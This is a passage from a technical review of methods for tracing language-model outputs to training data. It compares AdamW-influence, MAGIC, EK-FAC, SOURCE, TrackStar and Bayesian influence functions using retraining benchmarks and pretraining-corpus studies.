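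$$e_t(z)=\eta_t(I-M_t)\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\qquad M_{t-1}=M_t+\sum_{z\in\text{batch }t}e_t(z)\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^\top$$

At the last step $M$ is zero, so an example's embedding is just its gradient times the learning rate. At earlier steps, the embedding leaves out whatever part of the example's effect later batches override. Projecting the gradients and treating each layer separately makes $M$ small enough to store.

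For Pythia-410M trained on 1 percent of the Pile, a large public text collection, this method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, and used nearly the same disk space. Much of the speedup comes from recording projected gradients during training, when the software computes them anyway. LoGra has to go through all the data again after training, but it works on a model somebody else trained.

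The accuracy tests were much smaller. On a simple digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent, the embeddings had a high rank correlation with the true effect of removing an example, while the correlation for influence functions was very weak.

Wang and colleagues then used the embeddings to see when data matters most. In the Pythia run, examples from a very short period at the start had a large effect on the final model. Influence then dropped for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. The early gradients are large, and later gradients shrink so quickly that later data never fully overrides the effect of the early ones.

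In a follow-up training experiment, choosing better batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout. Doing so only in the first 4 percent of training gave about half the benefit. These results are useful support because the influence scores come from a formula for plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge using as a stand-in for Adam.

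### Why gradient-descent formulas fail under AdamW

The usual version of Adam for language models is AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues, including Wang, measured how much error the stand-in for AdamW introduces.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($v$). Leaving out a correction for the first steps, and writing $g_t$ for the batch gradient, $c$ for the weight decay and $\delta$ for a tiny constant, an update is

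$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,g_t+\beta_1\,m_{t-1},\qquad v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2+\beta_2\,v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tc)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\delta}$$

With plain gradient descent, removing an example from a batch shifts the parameters by the learning rate times that example's gradient. AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ breaks this rule. At the first step, with the start-up correction, $m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt v$ is its absolute value, so AdamW moves each parameter by the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. In the one-parameter model, the first batch gradient is −5, and without the point (1, 5) it is −3.75. AdamW moves the parameter up by 0.1 either way, so removing the point changes nothing at that step, whereas the gradient-descent formula predicts a shift of −0.125.

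The running averages also carry an example's gradient into later steps. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, about 37 percent of the gradient's contribution to $v$ remains after 1,000 steps.

The corrected method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient and follows the change through both averages as well as the parameters. Writing a dot for the rate of change as the example is removed:

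$$\dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t+\beta_1\,\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t+\beta_2\,\dot v_{t-1}$$

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tc)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\delta}-\frac{m_t\,\dot v_t}{2\sqrt{v_t}\,(\sqrt{v_t}+\delta)^2}\right)$$

At the step that used the example, $\dot g_t$ is minus the example's gradient (divided by the batch size if the loss is an average). At later steps, $\dot g_t$ is $H_t\dot\theta_t$, because the parameters are slightly different. In the first-step example, the two terms in the large brackets cancel, which correctly gives no change. MAGIC handles all this automatically because it differentiates the optimizer's code.

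Like data value embeddings, AdamW-influence makes one backward pass through training and can then handle any query. Its matrix is three times as wide, so the backward pass takes about three times the memory and computation. Random projection does not work here, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and a projection mixes them. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random selection of parameters and, for language models, average the scores over ten such selections.

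They compared both formulas with TSLOO by leaving out 50 training examples, one at a time. These are the rank correlations for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B on instruction data:

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Gradient-descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
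| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correction roughly doubles the correlation in most rows. In the reverse test, on digit classifiers trained with plain gradient descent, the old formula did much better, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.05 in one case. So the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, and a user who doesn't know which optimizer produced a model can't tell which formula to use.

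### Why the error grows with the learning rate and the steps that remain

The corrected scores are still far from perfect, especially on Llama. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the tangent-line approximation. Each step adds a small error, which grows with the learning rate because the parameters move farther from the point where the slope was calculated. These errors accumulate until the end of training, so scores for early examples are the least reliable. On the digit classifiers, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect for the last few steps at every learning rate they examined, but it was worse for earlier steps.

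The GPT-2 results fit this. With 256-token passages and a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of passages from 512 to 1,024 cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. With the stated batch size of 32 and three epochs, this doubled the number of training steps from 48 to 96. Pretraining runs are thousands of times longer. The finding about influential early data in the Pythia run therefore relies on the scores most susceptible to this error, and the batch-selection experiment is better evidence for it.

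I doubt that the tangent line explains everything, however.

MAGIC makes the same approximation and predicts retraining almost perfectly on GPT-2 fine-tuning runs. AdamW-influence also simplifies the Hessian, keeps only a small subset of parameters, and follows an optimizer that has not been adjusted for smoothness. Any of these could account for much of the gap.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. The estimate uses the learning rate and the square of how far removing the example has shifted the parameters at each step. On the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore discard the scores with the largest estimated errors, though nobody has yet shown that this works on a language model.

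### Looking K steps ahead to choose data

The same analysis suggests how to choose training data. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the loss on a validation set $K$ steps later, and trains on those with the largest estimated reductions. The estimate covers only the immediate effect when $K=0$ and would cover the full effect if $K$ were all the remaining steps. In practice, the full version means finishing one training run, scoring the data and then training again on the selection.

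A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. The best $K$ should therefore rise as the learning rate falls. It did on a digit classifier, where the best of 2, 5, 10 and 25 was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

For Llama 3.2-1B, Deng and colleagues used $K=2$ and kept four of every eight candidates from a set of instruction data. They measured perplexity, where lower is better, on questions in several languages:

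| Selection method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, two steps ahead | 1.89 | 1.76 |
| AdamW-influence, after a complete run | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| Gradient-descent formula, during training | 2.03 | 1.81 |
| TracIn, after a complete run | 2.15 | 1.96 |

Looking two steps ahead gave the best result in both columns of the table and avoided the extra training run. When a larger share of the candidates was kept, the differences between this method and selecting after a complete run were small enough to be noise. The table has no row for a random half of the data, so it ranks the selection methods but doesn't show how much any of them helps.

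## Retraining tests that compare the methods

Most developers have tested attribution methods on their own models with their own retraining runs, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In 2026, the Bergson and dattri-LLM teams each scored several methods against one shared set of retrained models.

### Bergson's test on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Ilyas and Engstrom's settings from the MAGIC paper wherever possible. They then retrained the model 400 times to test how well four methods predicted the loss on 50 test items. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares only rankings, and the Pearson correlation, which also depends on the relative sizes of the predicted changes:

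| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Going by squared Pearson correlations, MAGIC accounts for roughly 96 percent of the variation in loss between retrained models, SOURCE for 19 percent, EK-FAC for 9 percent and TrackStar for 4 percent. Some of the difference between EK-FAC and TrackStar is probably because TrackStar compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used no compression.

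The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals that reflect only the choice of retrained models. A different set of queries or a different original training run could change the scores by more than these margins.

### Whether the retraining kept the same seed

Quirke and colleagues don't state how much data each retraining run left out, or whether it used the original random seed. A fixed seed seems very likely. Bergson's trainer is deterministic, and it can drop a passage by setting its loss weight to zero, which keeps every other passage in the same batch and order. Ilyas and Engstrom, whose test Quirke and colleagues follow, also kept the seed fixed. And MAGIC could hardly have scored 0.983 if the data order had changed between runs, unless the order barely affected the loss.

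As in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, a fixed seed puts methods that predict an average at a disadvantage, and SOURCE is one of them. Suppose the loss after removing a subset $S$ in a run with seed $\xi$ is $a(S)+b(S,\xi)$, where $a$ is the average over seeds and $b$ is that run's departure from it. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated across subsets, even a perfect prediction of the average can only reach a correlation of

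$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}}$$

If $b$ has three times the variance of $a$, the limit is 0.5, and a score of 0.387 would be fairly good. Retraining with several seeds would show the limit for this GPT-2 run, but Quirke and colleagues don't report such a test. SOURCE could also exceed the limit, because it uses gradients and curvature from the run's own checkpoints and so may pick up some of $b$. EK-FAC has much the same handicap as SOURCE, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing either with MAGIC.

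Quirke and colleagues note that their scores for SOURCE and EK-FAC are comparable to published ones, which is mildly reassuring about their code. But the scores in the SOURCE paper came from removing half the data and averaging over seeds, so the two sets measure different things.

### dattri-LLM's test on three models

Liu and colleagues used trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO). They trained each model on 512 passages of 128 tokens, in a single pass of 16 AdamW updates. They replayed the run 50 times, each time removing one randomly chosen passage from its batch, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. To score a method, they calculated the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes across the 50 removals for each held-out passage, then averaged the 64 results. Removing one passage changes the loss very little, so they used full 32-bit precision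 and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
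| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed (Bergson) | 0.681 | 0.432 | – |
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

A dash means the method needed more GPU memory or disk space than the test allowed. The two smaller versions of AdamW-influence use only a random selection of gradient entries.

The top two methods on GPT-2, AdamW-influence and MAGIC, are effectively tied. Their scores come from one training run and 50 removals, and even the two uncompressed versions of EK-FAC, which should agree, differ by 0.017. AdamW-influence also comes from the same Illinois group as the library. Unlike MAGIC, it simplifies the Hessian, and the tie suggests that this does little harm on a run of only 16 steps.

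Neither method comes close to a perfect score, although MAGIC's derivative is exact up to rounding. The remaining error could come from the tangent-line approximation or from the difficulty of measuring such small changes in loss.

The better of the two reduced versions of AdamW-influence leads uncompressed EK-FAC by 0.10 on GPT-2, 0.21 on Qwen and 0.23 on OLMo. The lead grows with model size, but the models come from three different families, so size may not be the only cause.

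Some of the lead may also come from the learning rate, which rose briefly at the start of training and then fell steadily, so a passage in one of the last batches could hardly change the model, whatever it contained. If most removals changed the loss in the same direction, a method that uses the learning rate would get part of the ranking right without any information about the text. AdamW-influence and MAGIC use the learning rate at each step, while EK-FAC uses only the final model. Ranking the passages by learning rate alone would be a useful baseline, but Liu and colleagues don't include it.

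In the Bergson paper, Quirke and colleagues generally recommend the method closest to exact unrolling that a user has the compute to run. On Qwen, that advice would have meant choosing SOURCE over EK-FAC, even though EK-FAC was faster and more accurate. Liu and colleagues divided the 16 steps into four segments of four, which may have given SOURCE too few steps to average over in each segment.

### Why the two sets of scores can't be merged

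Bergson's version of EK-FAC scored 0.257 in one test and 0.681 in the other, both times on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, while MAGIC's score dropped from 0.983 to 0.833. SOURCE beat EK-FAC on GPT-2 in both tests, but comparing SOURCE's 0.387 from one test with EK-FAC's 0.681 from the other would wrongly suggest that EK-FAC is far better.

The main reason is that the two correlations are based on rankings of different things. Quirke and colleagues ranked retrained models, each missing a group of passages, and predicted each model's loss by adding up scores. This tests both whether each score is right and whether the scores add up correctly. Liu and colleagues ranked single passages, each removed from one step of training, so they didn't need to add scores. The fine-tuning runs also differed in length and batch size, which changes how hard the effects are to predict.

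Both tests probably kept the seed fixed. Many earlier LDS tests, including those for SOURCE, averaged over seeds, so their scores don't belong on either list.

### How seed noise can hide the effect of one example

Without a fixed seed, measuring the effect of one example can take hundreds of runs. Suppose that removing a document raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the document and one without it would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the effect. It would take about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error.

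Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and used unrolling to predict how one of its outputs would change when they removed single training examples. Across individual retrained models, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. It rose to nearly 0.9 when they averaged both over hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the improvement did not depend on reproducing the original run's random choices.

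Some of the poor leave-one-out results in earlier studies may therefore reflect too few retraining runs rather than bad predictions. But repeating this test on a language model would take an enormous amount of computation. Liu and colleagues fixed the seed, so they needed only one replay per passage, though their results describe only one run.

To predict the whole distribution of outputs across seeds, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train the model several times, then shift each trained model by the estimated effect of removing an example. The shifted models stand in for models retrained without it. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the two sets of outputs, and there are several ways to measure that difference:

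- Mean influence is the change in the average output. The ordinary LDS, averaged over seeds, tests how well a method ranks data by this measure.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the output differs between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance over which probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It responds to changes in the average, the spread and the shape.

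For example, suppose every run with a certain document outputs 3, while half the runs without it output 2 and the other half output 4. The mean influence is zero because the average is 3 in both cases. But removing the document raises the variance from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is 1.

The choice of measure changes which data seem important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models without random subsets of the concrete data and of a set of handwritten digits, then ranked the subsets by each measure. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence shared 47 percent of their subsets on the concrete data and 54 percent on the digits. The top tenths by mean and variance influence shared only 8 and 11 percent, about what chance would give.

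They recommend that benchmarks use a Wasserstein version of the LDS, which would also penalise a method for getting the size of an effect wrong. EK-FAC can rank effects well while its predictions are off by a large factor. To correct this, they multiply its inverse Hessian by a single number, chosen so that applying the exact Hessian and then the approximate inverse to a training gradient roughly recovers that gradient. The correction needs no retraining. It left the ordinary LDS unchanged and slightly improved the Wasserstein and variance versions.

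Unrolling was the only method that predicted changes in variance well. All the influence functions tested did poorly, including one with the full Hessian, so a better Hessian would probably not fix this.

### How much a better Hessian helps

Better curvature estimates improve predictions of retraining results averaged over seeds. The clearest evidence comes from ASTRA, the Toronto group's method for improving EK-FAC's answer step by step. Wang and colleagues gave EK-FAC and ASTRA the same damping in each setting, so any difference in score comes from how accurately each one inverts the Hessian. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data and averaged the results over seeds, which took 1,000 fine-tuned models for GPT-2 alone.

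ASTRA had an advantage in almost every setting, and averaging the scores of several trained models often increased it. The ASTRA paper attributes this to different bottlenecks in different settings. In some, the inverse is the main source of error, while in others a more accurate inverse helps little until averaging reduces the errors that come from treating one trained model as the only possible optimum.

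ASTRA is also easier to tune than the older iterative solver, LiSSA. On one query from each of four tasks, LiSSA's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and its scores were very sensitive to that choice. A step size of 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) asked which of EK-FAC's simplifications do the most damage. They used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they removed a random half of the data 100 times and retrained with 50 seeds each time, for a total of 5,000 models.

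They simplified the Hessian in four stages. First they replaced it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Next they ignored curvature that links different layers. They then switched to EK-FAC's compact description of each layer, and finally to K-FAC, which lacks the eigenvalue correction. The LDS generally fell at each stage. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much of the total fall came from each one:

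| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Full layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative figure means that EK-FAC did very slightly better than the more exact version at 10 epochs. By 1,000 epochs all the methods had similar scores, so the percentages there are shares of a small difference.

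A small error in approximating the Hessian can lower LDS a lot, depending on which stage of the approximation causes it. At 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton stage caused only 3.5 percent of the total error in the Hessian but 72 percent of the fall in LDS. ASTRA can't recover that loss because it inverts the Gauss-Newton matrix, but it can recover much of the LDS lost in the other three stages.

This could matter for language models, which developers often stop training before convergence. Language models also have many layers, and Hong and colleagues found that in deeper networks, links between layers grew stronger and the LDS fell for every method. But they tested no transformers and no network with more than eight layers. Instead of damping, they discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001. They didn't test other cutoffs, and Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions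 can matter a great deal.

### What a high LDS supports

A high LDS is good evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing random groups of examples, of about the size tested, from that training set. It is weaker evidence about the examples the method ranks highest, which are the ones most users look at. Suppose ten documents each change the loss on a query by 1, and 1,000 others each raise or lower it by 0.1. Across random removals of half the data, the ten and the 1,000 contribute equally to the variation in loss. A method that scored the 1,000 perfectly but gave the ten a score of zero would still have an LDS of about 0.7.

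Adding up scores is also riskier for the top-ranked documents than for a random group, because the top documents are often similar. Removing one may change little while the others remain, so the sum could badly underestimate the effect of removing them all.

If the seed was fixed, MAGIC's 0.983 result applies only to one fine-tuning run of one small model, not to the average over seeds.

Nearly all the retraining evidence comes from small models or short runs. The largest model in the Bergson and ASTRA comparisons is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, but their runs covered only about 65,000 tokens of further training. They measured only the effect of those tokens, so their scores are not evidence of how well the methods trace a model's behaviour to its original pretraining data. A method that scores well on a short run may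 also fail on a long one, as MAGIC did on the full run in *MathaMAGICal*.

EleutherAI's model collection *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k* is part of a study of how EK-FAC's LDS changes as the training set grows. It contains 100 GPT-2 models, each trained without a random 1 percent of about 8,000 passages. Other researchers can use these models to test their own methods without retraining any.

Bergson's documentation page *Evaluation* suggests a substitute test for models too large to retrain hundreds of times. The library can generate a set of invented facts and check whether an attribution method retrieves the training statements that logically imply a given answer. This takes far less computation than retraining, but a statement can imply an answer without having caused the model to give it.

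## Attribution over open pretraining corpora

The retraining tests so far mostly covered fine-tuning or brief extra training, but much of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Outsiders can trace an answer to pretraining text only if the developer has published that text. The two studies that set the pattern for this work come from Cohere and Google, and neither used a fully open model, one whose weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are all public. Studies of fully open models have mostly addressed narrower questions.

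### What each method needs from a release

| Method | Weights | Training text | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | none | everything to be searched | none |
| EK-FAC, LoGra, Bayesian influence functions | final model | the documents to be scored, plus a representative sample | none |
| TrackStar | final model | the same | the optimizer's estimates of squared gradients |
| SOURCE | several checkpoints | the same, plus the stage that used each document | learning rates, step counts, Adam's rescaling |
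| MAGIC, exact TSLOO | a checkpoint to restart from | everything after that point, in the exact order | full optimizer state and training code |

EleutherAI released its Pythia models with many checkpoints and the order in which they were trained on text from the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo models with their training data, first a corpus called Dolma and later its successors. Hugging Face describes its small SmolLM2 model as fully open too. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but their pretraining data is closed. An influence function can still score any text against a Llama model, but the score estimates the effect of adding a little of that text to the training data, whether or not it was already there.

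*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for guessing whether a model trained on a given text, reports that OLMo 2's pretraining mix combines web pages from a collection called DCLM, computer code from GitHub, and five parts of Dolma 1.7, mainly academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of this mix once. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion, or about one and a half passes, so it saw many documents twice. For those documents, deleting the text from the corpus is a different experiment from skipping one of its two appearances.

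Even with open data, researchers can easily search the wrong corpus. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched a ready-made index of Dolma 1.7 for OLMo 2's pretraining documents, although OLMo 2's web pages came from DCLM. The two collections probably overlap, but a document from the index may never have been in the training data. An example Bergson configuration by Quirke and colleagues pairs Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B with text from OLMo's mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This is a reasonable way to look for useful data, but researchers can't use the scores to tell where SmolLM3 learned something unless it trained on the same text.

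### Facts and reasoning in Cohere's models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues asked whether models solve simple maths problems by retrieving answers they have seen or by applying a method they have learned. They ran EK-FAC on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The team ranked 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, sampled from batches throughout training. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions from task types it got right at least 80 percent of the time. Both models calculated the slope between two points, while the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic and the larger one also solved linear equations. The team used the whole response as the query,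 including the step-by-step working.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure. For the reasoning questions, the team found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger.

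For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents in the sample that contained the answer to one of the steps, but these ranked below the top 500. By contrast, documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger.

Influence scores for different questions of the same reasoning type were also correlated across the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions had no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no reasoning. Shared wording therefore can't explain the whole effect, though Ruis and colleagues thought the formatting of the steps explained some of it.

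The team divided each influence score by the information content of the response (its negative log-probability) and found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. Code was over-represented among the most influential documents for reasoning, and pages from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange appeared about ten times as often as expected by chance. But code was also over-represented among the documents with the most negative influence, so a developer can't conclude from these rankings alone that adding more code would help.

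The sampling makes general methods easier to find than specific sources. If the sample contains one in a thousand pretraining documents, a worked problem that appears in 100 documents has only about a 10 percent chance of being in the sample, while a method that appears in 100,000 documents will turn up about 100 times. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could be relying on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the answers that are in the sample rank low, which supports their view.

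As another simplification, the team ignored the fine-tuning data, taking the responses and query gradients from fine-tuned models but the Hessian and document gradients from the pretrained ones. Its only removal test was on fine-tuning data. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did. This supports using EK-FAC in general, but it does not test the pretraining rankings.

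Outsiders can't rerun the study because Cohere's pretraining data is closed, but Ruis and colleagues published the questions, the responses and some of the relevant documents. They also checked their internal code against a public version of EK-FAC, and the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.99.

### How TrackStar scores a whole corpus

For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training made two passes through the English part of C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then used a method they call TrackStar to score every passage, rather than a sample, for thousands of queries.

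The derivation starts from the influence formula. Write $g_q$ for the gradient of the query's loss and $g_m$ for that of a training passage. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the inverse Hessian splits into two matching factors, $H^{-1}=A^\top A$, and

$$g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m=(Ag_q)\cdot(Ag_m)$$

A library can therefore apply $A$ to each training gradient once, store the result, and answer any later query with a dot product. TrackStar approximates this transformation in three steps and then divides by the lengths of the resulting vectors:

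$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

Here $V$ is the optimizer's estimate of the squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing by its square root keeps parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 dimensions, and $R$ approximates the Hessian as the sum of each projected gradient times its own transpose. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps long passages with large gradients from ranking at the top of every list.

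The team also changed $R$ to suit the task. All its queries used templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and the top results tended to resemble the template instead of the fact. TrackStar therefore mixes in the gradients of the queries themselves:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$$

For example, suppose the projected gradients have one direction for the template and one for the fact, and the query's gradient is (3, 1). A passage that only resembles the template, with gradient (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the query. One that only states the fact, with gradient (0, 1), has a similarity of 0.32. Suppose also that $R$ is diagonal, with an entry of 9 for the template, which every query shares, and 0.25 for the fact. Multiplying the gradients by $R^{-1/2}$ turns the query's into (1, 2), and the similarities become 0.45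 for the template passage and 0.89 for the one that states the fact.

On C4, the team set $\lambda$ to 0.99. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, gradients for OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents would take up roughly 750 terabytes, and storing them would first require computing a gradient for each document.

A release without the optimizer's estimates would probably still be usable. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, before the team mixed query gradients into $R$, adding the division by $\sqrt V$ barely changed the results.

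### Why BM25 found the facts and TrackStar found the influence

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 factual queries and judged the top passages in two ways. To test whether the passages stated the fact, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first passage states it, 1/2 if the second is the first to do so, and so on. To test whether the passages affected the model, they used the tail-patch score, the answer's gain in probability from one extra training step. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on all of C4:

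| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The first test is easy for BM25 because a passage that states a fact about Carleton College usually contains the words "Carleton College". TrackStar searches for any passage that would make the model more likely to give the answer. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, its top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have predicted Addis Ababa from the name. For a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that the poet was born in Amsterdam. About 62 percent of TrackStar's top passages contained at least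 part of the answer's name.

Some results were noise. One top passage for the answer "English" repeated a website notice about available languages many times, and each repetition added to the passage's gradient.

A passage that states a fact can also have little effect because the model already knows the fact. In the Wikipedia test, sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the text TrackStar retrieved. The model may well have learned the fact from such sentences early in training. A low tail-patch score is therefore poor evidence that BM25 found the wrong source.

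The tail-patch test also favours gradient methods. It measures the effect of a single training step, which matching gradients predict, as in TracIn, and TrackStar ranks passages by a version of that match at the same checkpoint. The test isn't circular, though, since the plain dot product of gradients did very badly on it. This may be because the optimizer, Adafactor, limits the size of each step, so a huge gradient gives a passage little advantage.

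TrackStar's top passages stated the queried fact more often as models grew and training continued. The method can also help explain a model's mistakes. For 28.5 percent of the 1,592 queries that the largest model got wrong, TrackStar found at least one passage that supported the wrong answer. Many of these answers were not really wrong, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor.

### Bayesian influence functions on Pythia

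Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how abilities develop during training, has done much of its attribution work on Pythia. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method makes many small random changes to the trained parameters $\theta^\star$ and records the loss on each training passage and each query. If a passage's loss and a query's loss tend to rise and fall together, training on the passage should help with the query.

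The samples come from a distribution that favours settings with a low training loss close to the trained model:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

The Bayesian influence of passage $z_m$ on the query $f$ is the negative covariance of the two quantities over these samples:

$$\text{BIF}(z_m,f)=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\bigr)$$

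In the one-parameter model from the start, with $\gamma$ at zero, this distribution is a bell curve centered at 2 with a variance of 0.1. The covariance between the loss on the point (1, 5) and the prediction at $x=3$ is −0.9, so the influence is 0.9, and deleting the point should lower the prediction by 0.9. The ordinary influence function gave the same answer. The two methods can differ when the loss isn't quadratic, because the covariance also includes effects that a tangent line misses.

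The method works on any kind of layer and computes the influence of every training token on every query token in a single run. On Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

In a timing test on Pythia models, the sampling method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC for the largest models. But the test scored only 400 passages from the Pile, each cut to at most 150 tokens, for 18 queries. Every sample needs a forward pass over all the passages, and the test used 2,000 samples. For a whole corpus, that would take as much computation as training on the corpus more than 600 times, since training on a passage takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. EK-FAC does most of its computation at the start and handles additional passages much more efficiently.

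Accuracy results are mixed. Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC at predicting the effects of retraining on small photographs. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, however, Bayesian influence functions had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the gradient dot product. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over sampling settings, and the team attributes the gap to immature sampling methods. They did no retraining on Pythia-2.8B, but they tried a query from the Anthropic study in which an assistant describes its objective. Neither method's top passages had an obvious connection to the query, possibly because there were only 400 passages to choose from and none was relevant.

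### Influence that changes during training

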